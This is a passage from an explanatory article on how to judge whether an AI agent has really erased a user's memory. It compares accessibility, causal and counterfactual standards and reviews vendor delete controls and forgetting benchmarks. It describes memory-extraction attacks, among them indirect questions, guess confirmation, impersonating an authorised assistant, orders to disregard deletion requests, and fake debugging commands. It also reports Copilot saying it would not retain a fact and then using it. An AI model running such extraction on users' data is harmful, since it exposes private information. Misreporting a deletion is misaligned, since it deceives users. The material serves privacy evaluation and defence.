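# Accessibility, causal and counterfactual standards for erasing an AI memory

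## What an AI agent stores when it remembers something

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that holds conversations, uses tools such as a calendar or a booking service, and carries information, called its memory, from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all keep some form of memory and give users some way to delete things from it. It is harder than it looks to tell whether a deletion has worked, because a single message leaves traces in several places and a system can clear some but miss others.

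A hypothetical user, Mara, exchanges 12 messages with her assistant over two sessions, writing the odd-numbered ones herself. In message 5 she says she wants to avoid the Northgate clinic because doctors there treated her for depression. The first session ends with message 6. A week later, in message 11, she asks for a check-up appointment, and in message 12 the assistant reports that it has booked one at another clinic, Eastfield. Mara then asks it to forget what she said about Northgate.

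Message 5 is the record, the item the user asks to erase. It contains a secret (the treatment) and a preference (avoid this clinic), and either can survive without the other. For example, a note that reads "prefers clinics other than Northgate" keeps the preference but not the secret. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), agents chose between two similar providers after a user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. Even with the saved record deleted, the agents still avoided that provider, and they never stated the reason. Similarly, someone who searched Mara's files for "depression" could find nothing and conclude that the record was gone, while the assistant kept steering her away from Northgate.

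### Context, memory store and weights

A language model on its own keeps nothing between replies. For each reply, the software around the model assembles the text the model is given, called the context. It includes standing instructions, the user's new message, recent turns of the conversation and anything the software has fetched from elsewhere. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the maximum context length as 400,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the OpenAI models it discusses. It adds that long contexts are expensive and that models tend to neglect material in the middle of them. Agents therefore keep older material in a memory store, a set of files or databases outside the model, and fetch it when it seems relevant.

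Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the arrangement as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(u_t,\; W_t,\; R(M_t, u_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $a_t$ is the reply, $W_t$ holds the recent turns of the current session and $M_t$ is the memory store. $R$ retrieves entries relevant to the message from the store. The three items in the outer brackets make up the context. Mara sends message 11 in a new session, so message 5 is no longer in $W_t$ and can affect the reply only through what $R$ retrieves.

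The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a context into a reply. It has no subscript $t$ because the store changes after every turn and the weights do not. The model uses the weights to produce a reply but does not alter them. They change only in training, a separate process in which software compares the model's output on example texts with the desired output and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Talking to an assistant does not start training. Whatever the assistant "learned" from message 5 is therefore stored, at first, in text, files and temporary working data, all of which an operator can in principle find and remove.

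A chat can still change the model's weights later, if the provider uses it as training data. For personal accounts, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. Suppose Mara's setting was on and a training run included her chat before she made her request. The influence of message 5 would then be spread over a vast number of weights, with no single entry to delete, and clearing the memory store would not remove it. Removing the influence of training data from a model is called machine unlearning, a field with its own definitions of exact and certified removal. If the setting was off, everything that message 5 changed lies outside the weights.

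### Where message 5 goes

The most obvious copy is in the chat log, which holds the message word for word. The log also holds message 6, in which the assistant replied that it would leave Northgate out of its suggestions because of her treatment there. Message 6 is a derived memory, meaning something the agent wrote or computed after reading the record. Derived memories matter even inside a single conversation. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and later wants that removed. Deleting the statement and the chatbot's acknowledgement is not enough, because a reader can still work out the city from two later answers. Ohrimenko found the same problem in Gemini, which lets a user delete individual prompts but keeps other replies that depended on them. The problem can persist even when old messages drop out of the context. In another of her examples, the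 model saw only the last five messages, but it could still see the city because one of those five was a reply that had repeated it.

Many systems also extract facts during the conversation. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how this works in mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers add to agents. When new messages arrive, the software searches the store for related memories, and a language model reads the messages and memories together and writes new entries. For Mara, the result might be "Avoids the Northgate clinic; past treatment for depression". Some products filter what they save at this point. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health unless the user turns that on. A filter like this would probably keep out the depression treatment but might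 well let through the clinic preference, since wanting to avoid a clinic does not obviously count as health information.

At the end of the first session, the agent writes a summary: "Talked about work stress, a past depression treatment at Northgate, and finding a new clinic." Some days later it uses the summary to update Mara's profile, the short description it adds to the context of every new conversation. The new line reads "Looking for a clinic other than Northgate". The model that wrote this line never had message 5 in its context, so a search for entries written directly from message 5 would miss it. Only a recorded chain from the record through the summary to the profile would lead to it. Derived entries like this make up a large part of what an agent stores. When Ameur and colleagues ran a small model over 2,795 turns of conversation, it wrote 967 derived entries, and Xie and colleagues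 point out that some systems keep the same information as raw turns, extracted facts and compressed notes.

To find entries by meaning, the software turns each one into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores these lists in a search index. When Mara asks for a check-up, the software computes an embedding for her request and fetches the entries closest to it, including the Northgate fact. Ameur and colleagues count embeddings as derived data because an attacker can recover much of the original text from them, even though a person can't read it directly from a list of 384 numbers.

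The key-value cache also holds a copy of sorts. As a model reads its context, it computes intermediate numbers for every token, called keys and values, which it uses to produce later tokens. Serving software (the programs that run the model for users) saves these numbers so that they don't have to be recomputed for the next reply. By message 12, the cache for Mara's second session holds numbers computed from her profile line and from the saved fact that the search brought back. Deleting the fact from the store does not remove these numbers. Cutting only the fact's portion out of the cache is not enough either, because the model attended to the fact while computing everything after it. When Yao and colleagues tried this, the information still came through in many episodes. But the cache is temporary, and the software can discard it and rebuild it from clean text, which takes some computation.

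All of this sits on ordinary storage. A database that deletes a row commonly leaves the old bytes in what engineers call free pages until new data overwrites them. Search indexes often mark an embedding as deleted but keep it in the file. Last night's backup contains the log, fact, summary, profile and index as they were before Mara's request.

Unlike everything else on the list, the Eastfield appointment is not in the assistant's storage. It is an entry in a clinic's booking system, and it exists because of message 5. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over long periods, classes such things as external commitments, which are not memory records but should stay traceable to the internal state that authorised them. The method that Yao and colleagues propose for making an agent forget carries a guarantee only if the agent has taken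 no irreversible outside action since it received the record, and here it has taken one. It is also unclear what Mara would want done about the appointment, as she presumably still needs a check-up. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so a confirmation email from Eastfield could become a new source for the same profile line.

### What the delete button reaches

Products usually offer more than one delete control, each for a particular kind of stored item. The table summarizes what vendors say about their controls, based on OpenAI's memory page, OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The last row reports what Ameur and colleagues found when they read mem0's code.

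| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Stops future personalisation from using the entry | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log of the entry for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Takes the chat out of view at once and out of OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memories made from the chat; copies already stripped of identity, or that OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
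| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original source |
| Claude: delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Memory entries made from it, which the user must delete one by one |
| Claude, older version of memory: delete a chat | Removes the conversation and, within 24 hours, its content from the memory summary | Not stated |
| mem0 2.2.1: delete a memory | Removes the live entry | The old text, which the same operation writes into a history table |

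Under Anthropic's older design, which it still describes for some enterprise users, deleting the chat would also have cleared Mara's summary. Under the current design, entries remain after the conversation they came from is deleted. Mara can see and edit each entry, but she has to remember to delete the entry as well as the chat. Deleting only the entry would not be enough to remove the information either, because Claude's chat search is a separate feature that looks through past conversations, and message 5 would still be among them.

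OpenAI advises someone in Mara's position to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first shared the information, then remove it from anywhere else it appears, including the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Doing all of this would remove most of the readable copies. She would also lose a whole conversation to get rid of one message, because ChatGPT, as Ohrimenko notes, has no way to delete a single prompt. And she could not be sure she had found everything, since OpenAI states that the memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a reply may not show every factor that shaped it.

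Some of the places on Mara's list have no delete button. Neither company's help pages mention key-value caches or backups, although OpenAI's promise of permanent deletion within 30 days, taken at face value, presumably covers backups. Yao and colleagues found that deleting the saved record did not change how much an agent revealed later in the same session, because its answers, summaries and plans already contained the information. Deleting data also does not cancel the appointment at Eastfield.

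Asking an assistant whether it has forgotten something tells a user little. In Ohrimenko's test of Copilot, the user removed a sensitive fact from the list of saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, then referred to it in its next answer, having found it in the chat history. An assistant that accurately reports an empty memory list may be describing only one of the eight places where the information could be stored.

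Suppose Mara has pressed every button available to her and the provider tells her that her memory has been erased. The provider might mean that nobody can recover message 5, that the message no longer affects what the assistant does, or that the assistant is indistinguishable from one that never received it. Each of these could be true while another is false, so whether the memory has been erased depends on which test is used.

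## Three standards for calling a memory erased

To test the provider's claim, an engineer runs the agent on Mara's history, deletes the record, and then examines an object, which may be the agent's later replies, the numbers inside the running model, or the files on disk. Let $r$ be the content of the record, which for Mara is the text of message 5, and let $r'$ be some other text Mara might have typed in its place. $O_r$ is the object the engineer examines after deleting $r$, and $O_{r'}$ is the object she would examine if message 5 had read $r'$ and she had deleted that. $O_{\text{never}}$ is the corresponding object in the never-saw twin, an agent with the same history except that message 5 never arrived. Language models choose their words partly at random, so each of these is a random quantity, and $\sim$ means that two of them have the same probability distribution.

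### Accessibility

An agent meets the accessibility standard when no specified observer, using specified means, can recover the record. Computer security has long used a similar standard. In *SoK*, a survey of secure deletion, Reardon, Basin and Capkun count data as securely deleted if an adversary with some form of access to the system cannot recover it.

"Recover" needs care, because an observer can guess. Depression is common, and someone who had never seen Mara's files might guess it and be right. The fair comparison is between guessing with the store and guessing without it, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formula for the difference:

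$$I_{\mathcal V}(O \to R) = H_{\mathcal V}(R \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(R \mid O), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(R \mid O)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[O](R)\big]$$

$R$ is the content of the record, which the observer does not know, and $O$ is the object she examines after the deletion. $\mathcal V$ is the class of guessing procedures she can use. A procedure $f$ takes the object and assigns a probability to each possible content, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the true content. $H_{\mathcal V}(R \mid O)$ is the lowest average penalty a procedure in the class can achieve with the object, and $H_{\mathcal V}(R \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. The record passes when the two are equal.

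Suppose the observer knows that Northgate treated Mara for one of four conditions, all equally likely. Without the store, her best prediction gives each condition a probability of one quarter, for a penalty of 2 bits. If the session summary survives, a procedure that reads it gives depression a probability of 1 and incurs no penalty, so the store is worth 2 bits to her. If nothing useful survives, her penalty remains 2 bits and the store is worth nothing. Xu and colleagues also require the class to include procedures that ignore the object, so having the store can never leave her worse off.

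The answer depends heavily on the class. Xu and colleagues use the example of intercepted encrypted messages. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so in principle they are as informative as the plain text, but they give a person reading them almost no usable information. Decrypting them increases the usable information, although in Shannon's theory processing data cannot add information to it. Mara's search index is similar because software can recover much of the text from an embedding, but a person cannot. An index that still holds her embedding therefore passes if $\mathcal V$ contains only people reading files, but fails if $\mathcal V$ includes that software. A provider's claim can also be true when it is made and become false later, when somebody writes a better decoder.

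Reardon and colleagues explicitly leave out derivative works and the flow of information through a system. The provider would meet their definition by scrubbing message 5 from the disk, even if it kept Mara's profile line, "Looking for a clinic other than Northgate".

### The causal standard

An agent meets the causal standard when what it does no longer depends on what the record said:

$$O_r \sim O_{r'} \quad \text{for every pair of contents } r, r'$$

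Hunt and Sands (2008) work this out for ordinary computer programs in *Just Forget It*. A program completely erases a variable if changing only that variable's starting value makes no difference to the final state of memory. One of their examples adds one to a counter and then overwrites a credit card number with zero, which erases the number. If the program instead adds one only when the card is a Visa, it still overwrites the number with zero but no longer erases it, because the counter depends on the type of card. Mara's profile line is like the counter, because it can still depend on message 5 after the agent has completely overwritten that message.

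Hunt and Sands also describe an easy mistake, in which a program reads a number and, only if the number is zero, overwrites it and declares it erased. The declaration is true, but it reveals that the number was zero. An assistant that ran its deletion routine only on health information would have the same flaw, since a log entry reading "one item deleted" would reveal that Mara's message had been about her health. Hunt and Sands avoid this by settling, when the program reads the input, the point by which it will have erased that input, whatever its value.

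### The counterfactual standard

An agent meets the counterfactual standard when the observer cannot distinguish it from its never-saw twin:

$$O_r \sim O_{\text{never}} \quad \text{for every content } r$$

Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, apply a definition of this kind to any organisation that collects data. They compare a real run, in which a user sends data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal run in which the user sends nothing, not even the deletion request. Leaving out the request matters because anyone who reads Mara's request to forget what she said about Northgate learns that she said something about it. The twin received neither message 5 nor the request, so an agent that keeps the request in its chat log fails if the object being judged is its files.

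The twin's later history also needs a rule. Mara's later messages stay as she typed them, but the assistant's replies could be kept as recorded or written again. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, leaves out the record and keeps every later message as recorded. Yao and colleagues have the agent write its later summaries and plans again. Under Ramesh's rule, the twin's history would also include message 6, which repeats the reason Mara gave, so an agent that kept message 6 could pass. From here on, the twin writes its own replies.

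An exact match is often too much to ask, so most definitions allow some tolerance. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, use one that carries over directly. Two distributions are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-indistinguishable if, for every event $E$,

$$\Pr[O_r \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O_{\text{never}} \in E] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two swapped. Say the twin picks Northgate half the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the agent passes if it picks Northgate between about 45.2% and 54.8% of the time. The certified definitions of machine unlearning put the same kind of bound on a model's weights.

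### Naming the observer and the object

We can't check any of these formulas without specifying what $O$ is and who observes it, and much of the disagreement over whether a system has erased something comes from people specifying these differently. When Copilot told Ohrimenko's user that it would not retain a fact, this may have been true of the list of saved memories, but it was false of the chat history.

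Researchers who write formal definitions of deletion also disagree about what must be erased. Suppose Alice posts on a public message board, Bob reads the post, Alice asks for its deletion, and the board removes it from storage. The board fails under Garg and colleagues' definition, which covers everything other people have seen as well as the board's own memory. They accept this result, arguing that an organisation that passes data on loses the ability to delete it everywhere. They also offer a weaker version for organisations that forward deletion requests to whoever received the data.

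Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, reply that this conflates deletion with privacy. Under their definition, an organisation passes if someone could reconstruct its state from what other people have seen, as is true of the message board. Cohen and colleagues object that this is too lenient, because a board that logged who had read each post could keep Alice's post forever once Bob had seen it. They instead take other people's messages as given and test whether the organisation could plausibly have reached its present state from those messages alone. Under this test, the board has to delete Alice's post but can keep any copy Bob has made in a post of his own.

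In Mara's case, the Eastfield clinic is in Bob's position, because message 5 led the assistant to make a booking there. The provider can pass by clearing its own storage if the object is limited to that storage, but not if the object includes Eastfield's booking system. Cohen and colleagues' approach seems the most sensible for an assistant, since it holds the provider responsible for deleting what it keeps, even if somebody else has a copy.

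Cohen and colleagues apply the condition to stored state as well as future behaviour because an organisation that behaved perfectly but kept its old state could publish that state later. This makes the test stricter in ways an engineer might not expect. Garg and colleagues point out that if a server stores files one after another, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal its size, and sometimes its owner. The usual fix is history-independent storage, in which the layout on disk depends only on what the store now contains. Godin and Lamontagne show that an organisation whose data structures are all history-independent meets their definition. A memory layer like mem0 is not history-independent, because it keeps a history table.

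Whether a memory counts as erased can depend on the observer. Ramesh tested Kimi Linear, a model that folds much of a conversation into a running numerical state, on 40 synthetic conversations, each with one record to remove. One remedy hid the record's entries from the model's attention mechanism. An observer who simply asked for the deleted value did not get it in any of the 40 conversations. A second observer already suspected a particular value and could see the probability the model gave it in answer to three fixed questions. This observer's test had an AUC of 0.740, meaning it would rank an edited state above a clean one about 74 times in 100, compared with 50 for chance. The remedy therefore meets the accessibility standard for the first observer but not the second. The records were artificial and the questions fixed in advance, so a determined attacker might do better.

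### Which standard implies which

For a fixed object and observer, the counterfactual standard implies the causal one. If $O_r$ and $O_{r'}$ each have the same distribution as $O_{\text{never}}$, they have the same distribution as each other. With a tolerance, the bound is looser. If $O_r$ and $O_{r'}$ are each within $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ of $O_{\text{never}}$, they are within $\big(2\varepsilon,\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta\big)$ of each other.

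The implication holds only if the counterfactual standard is met for every possible content of the record, which a test on one record cannot establish. If message 5 had said only that Mara once walked past Northgate, the assistant would probably choose clinics just as its twin does, even if it had deleted nothing. Different content in that message could still have influenced its choice.

Files can pass the causal standard and still fail the counterfactual one, because the causal standard compares possible contents only with each other, not with the absence of a record. If the deletion routine always leaves the note "the user deleted one message on 3 March", the note is the same whatever the message said, so the files can pass the causal standard. They fail the counterfactual standard because the twin, which never had the message, has no such note.

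An agent that meets the causal standard for some object also meets the accessibility standard for anyone who sees only that object. If the object has the same distribution for every content, it carries no information about the content, and Xu and colleagues prove that its usable information is then zero for every class of procedures. The converse requires an observer with no limits. For that observer, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which is zero only if the object and the content are independent, and independence gives the causal standard for every content that had some chance of occurring. So when the two standards give different results for the same object, the accessibility claim concerns a limited observer.

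The words "sees only that object" matter because whether a system has erased a secret depends on what the observer has seen. *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies* (Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands, 2011) describes a system that scrambles a secret with a random one-time key and then overwrites the key. The scrambled text is equally likely to be anything, whatever the secret was, so someone who sees only the final state learns nothing about the secret, but someone who also saw the key can recover all of it.

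If the agent's whole internal state matches the twin's, their replies will match too, as long as Mara sends both the same messages, because the agent computes its replies from its state and her messages. The whole state must include everything the agent can read, including a connected inbox that contains a confirmation email from Eastfield. Matching replies do not guarantee matching files, since an agent can hold a file it never opens. A record can also influence the agent even if outsiders can't read it. If the assistant encrypts its notes and holds the key, a thief who copies the disk learns nothing about Northgate, but the assistant still avoids it.

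### Five remedies for Mara

An invented example puts numbers on these gaps. After the deletion, Mara starts a new conversation and asks the assistant to choose between Northgate and Eastfield for a check-up. The example ignores the appointment it has already booked. Her twin, which remembers everything else about her, picks Northgate 50% of the time. The causal test needs a second possible version of message 5, in which she said she wanted to go back to Northgate because the doctors there had treated her depression so well.

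For the accessibility standard, the object is every file the provider holds, including backups, and the observer searches their text for any mention of the treatment. For the causal and counterfactual standards, the object is the choice of clinic, and the observer can repeat the request from the same starting point as often as she likes. The choice has only two outcomes, so the percentage for one of them gives the whole distribution.

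| Remedy | Picks Northgate | Picks Northgate if message 5 had praised it | Accessibility | Causal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the assistant to keep quiet about message 5 | 0% | 100% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Delete every text that names the treatment; a "prefer other clinics" note remains | 10% | 90% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Wipe all memory | 70% | 70% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
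| Delete everything from the live system; one copy remains in an offline backup | 50% | 50% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Replay | 50% | 50% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Telling the assistant to keep quiet changes only what it says. Message 5 is still on disk and still determines the choice of clinic. Mara might be satisfied anyway, because the assistant would never mention her treatment again.

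After the provider deletes every text that names the treatment, a search finds nothing, but the leftover note lowers the chance of choosing Northgate to 10%. If message 5 had praised Northgate, the note would have favoured it and raised that chance to 90%. The deletion meets the accessibility standard only if the observer is not very perceptive, because someone who read the note would learn the preference at once and might wonder about the reason for it.

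The verdict also depends on what Mara wanted to delete. Del Tedesco and colleagues describe partial erasure with a ticket machine that forgets all but the last four digits of a card number, so only card numbers that share those digits must look alike to an observer. If Mara wanted to keep the preference and lose only the treatment, the relevant comparison would be between messages that express the same preference but name different treatments. All of those messages leave the same note, so this remedy would pass the causal standard for the treatment alone.

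Wiping all memory removes any trace of message 5, so the assistant picks Northgate 70% of the time whatever the message said. The twin picks it 50% of the time. Perhaps Northgate is the larger clinic and an assistant that knows nothing about Mara usually suggests it, while the twin remembers from another message that she works near Eastfield. The causal standard doesn't detect that the assistant has forgotten where she works, but comparison with the twin does, so a wipe can pass the causal standard and still fail the counterfactual one.

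With the backup, the assistant's choices are exactly right, but a copy of message 5 still exists. This remedy would pass all three standards if the provider's claim covered only the live system, but would fail all three if it covered all stored files, because the backup differs from the twin's and depends on what message 5 said. The provider might also restore the backup after a disk failure, and the assistant would go back to avoiding Northgate.

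Replay means returning to a state saved before the record arrived and running the rest of the history again without it. It passes every standard here because the example stipulates that no copies survive, which would need checking in a real system. Ramesh found that replay matched the never-stored state in every part of the model's memory that he audited, in all 80 conversations he tried, but he checked the running model and not a provider's backups.

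An operator could also easily fake a match with the twin on a single choice by leaving message 5 in the store and adding a rule that the assistant must toss a coin between Northgate and Eastfield. The assistant's choices would then pass the causal and counterfactual standards. Including other requests in the object, such as asking which clinics Mara has had trouble with, would expose the trick. A wider object makes a pass more meaningful but requires more testing.

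The experiment by Yao and colleagues with two similar providers comes close to this table, with 60 choices for each remedy. An agent that had never seen the user's objection avoided the provider 32% of the time. After an instruction to forget, or deletion of the saved record, agents avoided it every time. Removing the original statement but keeping what the agent had derived from it lowered the figure only to 80%. Replay lowered it to 32%, the same as for the agent that had never seen the objection. Since the agents never stated the objection, every remedy would have passed a search of their answers. Replay would have looked like a failure if the rate for an agent with no objection had been assumed to be 50%, a natural assumption with two similar providers.

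## Checking that a record can no longer be retrieved

In the clinic example, a remedy met the accessibility standard when a text search of the provider's files found no mention of Mara's treatment. An empty search is weak evidence on its own, because the searcher may have used the wrong word or looked in the wrong file. In a proper test, the tester first specifies the observer and what that person can do. The tester then lists every place where a copy may be, tries to recover the record from each, and reports the success rate alongside the rate for an account that never held the record.

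Suppose the tester creates 100 accounts for invented users like Mara. Each user tells the assistant that Northgate treated her for one of four conditions, picked at random, and later asks it to forget. The tester also picks a condition for each user in another 100 accounts, but these users never mention it. An observer then guesses the condition for every account. She will be right about 25 times in the accounts where the user never mentioned it. If she is right 40 times in the accounts where the user asked the assistant to forget, something has probably survived. If she is right 28 times, the tester can't tell whether anything survived, because luck often moves the count by four or five.

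The tester also needs some accounts where the user mentions a condition and never asks for deletion. If the observer is right only 25 times on these accounts too, her method can't find the record even when it is in the store, so her failure after the deletions is no evidence that the records can't be retrieved.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists met the same problem in people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966), participants studied a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The words belonged to named categories, with one, two or four words in each. The experimenters tested recall immediately afterwards, either with the category names as cues or without them. Participants recalled more words with the cues, and the difference was larger for longer lists and smaller categories. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded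 that many of the words people had failed to recall were still in memory and could be recalled with the right cue.

In their terms, such a word was available but not accessible. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name, which a person may fail to produce now but recall later or recognise in a list. The paper also describes an experiment in which Tulving tested people three times in a row on the same list, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests. A single failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the memory is gone.

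Retrieval from an agent's memory store also depends on cues, since a search returns only the entries closest to the user's message, often five or ten. "Do I have any medical history?" might not retrieve a note about avoiding Northgate, while "Which clinics should I stay away from?" probably would, even though the note is available both times. A provider can therefore meet the accessibility standard while a record is still available. If the provider says it has met that standard, a reader may well think the record is gone.

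### Five observers

The table orders observers roughly by how much access they have.

| Observer | What she has | How a tester plays the part | Copies of message 5 she might reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who asks | The chat window | Asks plainly about the record | Saved fact, summary, profile line |
| A user who probes | The chat window and patience | Rephrases, guesses, asks for related facts, tries to override instructions | The same entries, when a better cue brings them up |
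| Someone who sees probability scores | The probabilities the model gives to possible words | Compares the score of a suspected value with the scores of others | Traces too faint to appear in an answer, such as those in a key-value cache |
| An operator | Live files, logs and search indexes | Reads the databases and runs software that turns embeddings back into text | Hidden entries, history tables, chat logs |
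| A thief with files and backups | Copies of the disks, old and new | Uses forensic tools | Bytes left in free pages, last month's backup |

A record hidden from one observer may still be visible to the next, as in Ramesh's test of Kimi Linear. The order of the last two rows can also reverse, because an operator usually holds the keys to encrypted files and a thief may not.

In official guidance on wiping disks, whether data counts as erased also depends on the observer. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Rev. 2, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The July public draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), describes attackers ranging from someone at a keyboard with no special tools to a state with an advanced laboratory. An organisation chooses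 its method according to how sensitive the data is and who might try to recover it.

The same draft assumes that the organisation already knows where its sensitive information is, and treats finding it as out of scope. That is reasonable for a drawer of old hard drives, but when an agent has copied message 5 into a summary, a profile and an index, finding the copies may be the hardest part of erasing the message.

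### Asking in the chat window

BEMULA, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests what happens when a user asks an agent to forget something. It contains 50 synthetic multi-session conversations, with 135 requests to forget and 1,742 test questions. Some requests cover a single fact, and others cover a whole category, such as the user's finances or everything from a particular month. Each conversation also has a control version, where small talk replaces the requests. A system usually earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it could produce that fact in the control version, so a system that never stored anything can't score well. Each test question comes in a fresh session, so the system must answer from memory. A language model grades the replies, and it agreed with a human grader on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

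The researchers tested six memory systems and a plain language model with the whole transcript in its context, using up to three underlying models. To pass a request, a system had to handle every question about it correctly and retain three unrelated facts about the user. No system passed more than 2 of the 135 requests, and most passed none. The test is strict because one mistake fails the request, but scores on more lenient measures were also poor. Running on GPT-5.6-Luna, mem0 answered 89.7% of questions about the target facts correctly when nobody had asked it to forget them. After the requests, it earned credit for forgetting on 8.5%.

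In most of the systems, the request changed nothing in the store. The simplest one treated "please forget this" as another piece of conversation and saved it. LightMem, which compresses what it stores, runs its updates offline, too late for the request to take effect. In either kind of system, Mara's request would leave message 5 in the store.

LangMem, a memory toolkit from LangChain, was the only system with a working way to remove entries during a conversation, which the researchers had to switch on. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it forgot more than the other memory systems, but it also lost much that it hadn't been asked to forget, including a user's street address, and could still answer only 20% of the questions about unrelated facts.

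BEMULA also tests each deleted fact with five kinds of attack. The attacker can ask for the fact indirectly, offer a guess for the agent to confirm, claim to be the user's authorised assistant, tell the agent to disregard earlier requests to delete, or piece the fact together from related ones. Confirming a guess resembles Koriat's point about recognising a name in a list. Against four of the systems that forgot least, the indirect question and the guess usually worked best, and orders to disregard the deletion usually worked worst. The plain model with the full transcript had its lowest scores against those orders. It "forgot" by following an instruction in its context, so a later instruction could cancel the earlier one.

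A system gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack succeeded in the control version. Attacks that never worked therefore also lower the attack scores, so the scores are not leak rates. More importantly, BEMULA tests whether an agent acts on a request in conversation. The researchers never called any system's delete function, so a user who presses a delete button may get a different result.

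### Refusals

An agent that declines to answer may still have the information. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the full transcript of the conversation, failed 81 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of those failures it replied "I don't have that information." A tester who had asked only about the deleted facts would have counted the same reply as a success.

Refusals can also depend on the style of the question. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted secret codes in agents' memories and tried to extract them with plain questions, indirect questions, and commands that imitated a developer's debugging session. GPT-4o-mini refused the debugging commands every time. But when its memory contained the users' raw messages, the most successful kind of question still recovered the code about 70% of the time, averaged over settings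 that fetched different amounts of memory. A tester who tried only the debugging commands would have concluded that the memory was secure.

A refusal can reveal information. If Mara's assistant discusses every clinic in town except Northgate, an observer learns that it is hiding something about Northgate. An account that never held message 5 would have no reason to refuse, so a refusal should count in the assistant's favour only if the never-told account also refuses.

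### Calling the delete function directly

Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tests a memory store without the surrounding conversation. The benchmark, ForgetEval, loads facts into the store, calls the store's functions for replacing or deleting them, then searches the store and checks the top ten results. A case passes if those results include every fact that should remain and none that should have been removed. The benchmark scores cases by text matching, so no language model has to judge an answer.

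On 1,000 cases generated from templates, two of the stores passed more than 99% and mem0 passed 88.8%. MemPalace, which deliberately keeps everything word for word and has no way to delete, passed none. Yang then tried 385 harder cases. In some, the store had to delete one email address and keep another that began the same way. In others, the name to delete was written in a different script from the stored one. The three conventional stores that could delete passed between 62.9% and 68.3% of these cases. Their matching rules could not link different spellings of the same person's name, and they passed none of the cases with a different script.

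Using a language model during deletion to decide which entries the request covers raised the pass rate to between 91.7% and 93.2%. It also slowed each case from a fraction of a second to about 2.3 seconds, which seems acceptable for an operation that users perform rarely.

The size of that improvement is less certain. One of the stores is Yang's own, and DeepSeek-V3, the model that helped with deletions, had also drafted 253 of the 385 cases. Yang acknowledges the overlap and collected 77 more cases from four outside contributors. On those, the language model still improved results by 11.7 and 18.1 percentage points in the two stores that used it, compared with 28 to 30 points on the in-house cases.

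mem0's 88.8% here and 8.5% in BEMULA measure different things. Yang's software told the store exactly which operation to perform, while in BEMULA a language model inside mem0 had to notice a request in conversation and decide to act on it. For Mara, the outcome depends on what the product does between her sentence and the delete function, so a provider that quotes a score like Yang's has shown only that the second half works.

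ForgetEval also checks only search results. A fact ranked eleventh would pass as forgotten, and so would the old text in mem0's history table. The observer in Yang's test can only search, so she has less access than an operator.

### When a summary outlives the message

Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment shows how much a summary can preserve. They inserted three sentences into each chat history in LongMemEval, a public collection of long chats. Each sentence had the form "my private session token is", followed by a code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that produces the right one must have got it from memory. A tester hardly needs to compare against accounts that never held the code, because their success rate would be practically zero.

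The agents stored each history in one of three ways: as raw messages, as a list of key facts about the user, or as a one-sentence summary of each session. The researchers then applied five kinds of deletion:

- leaving everything alone, as a control
- scrubbing the code from the raw messages only
- scrubbing the raw messages and writing the summaries again from the clean text
- scrubbing the code from every layer and dropping any entries left empty
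- replacing the code with a redaction mark in every layer

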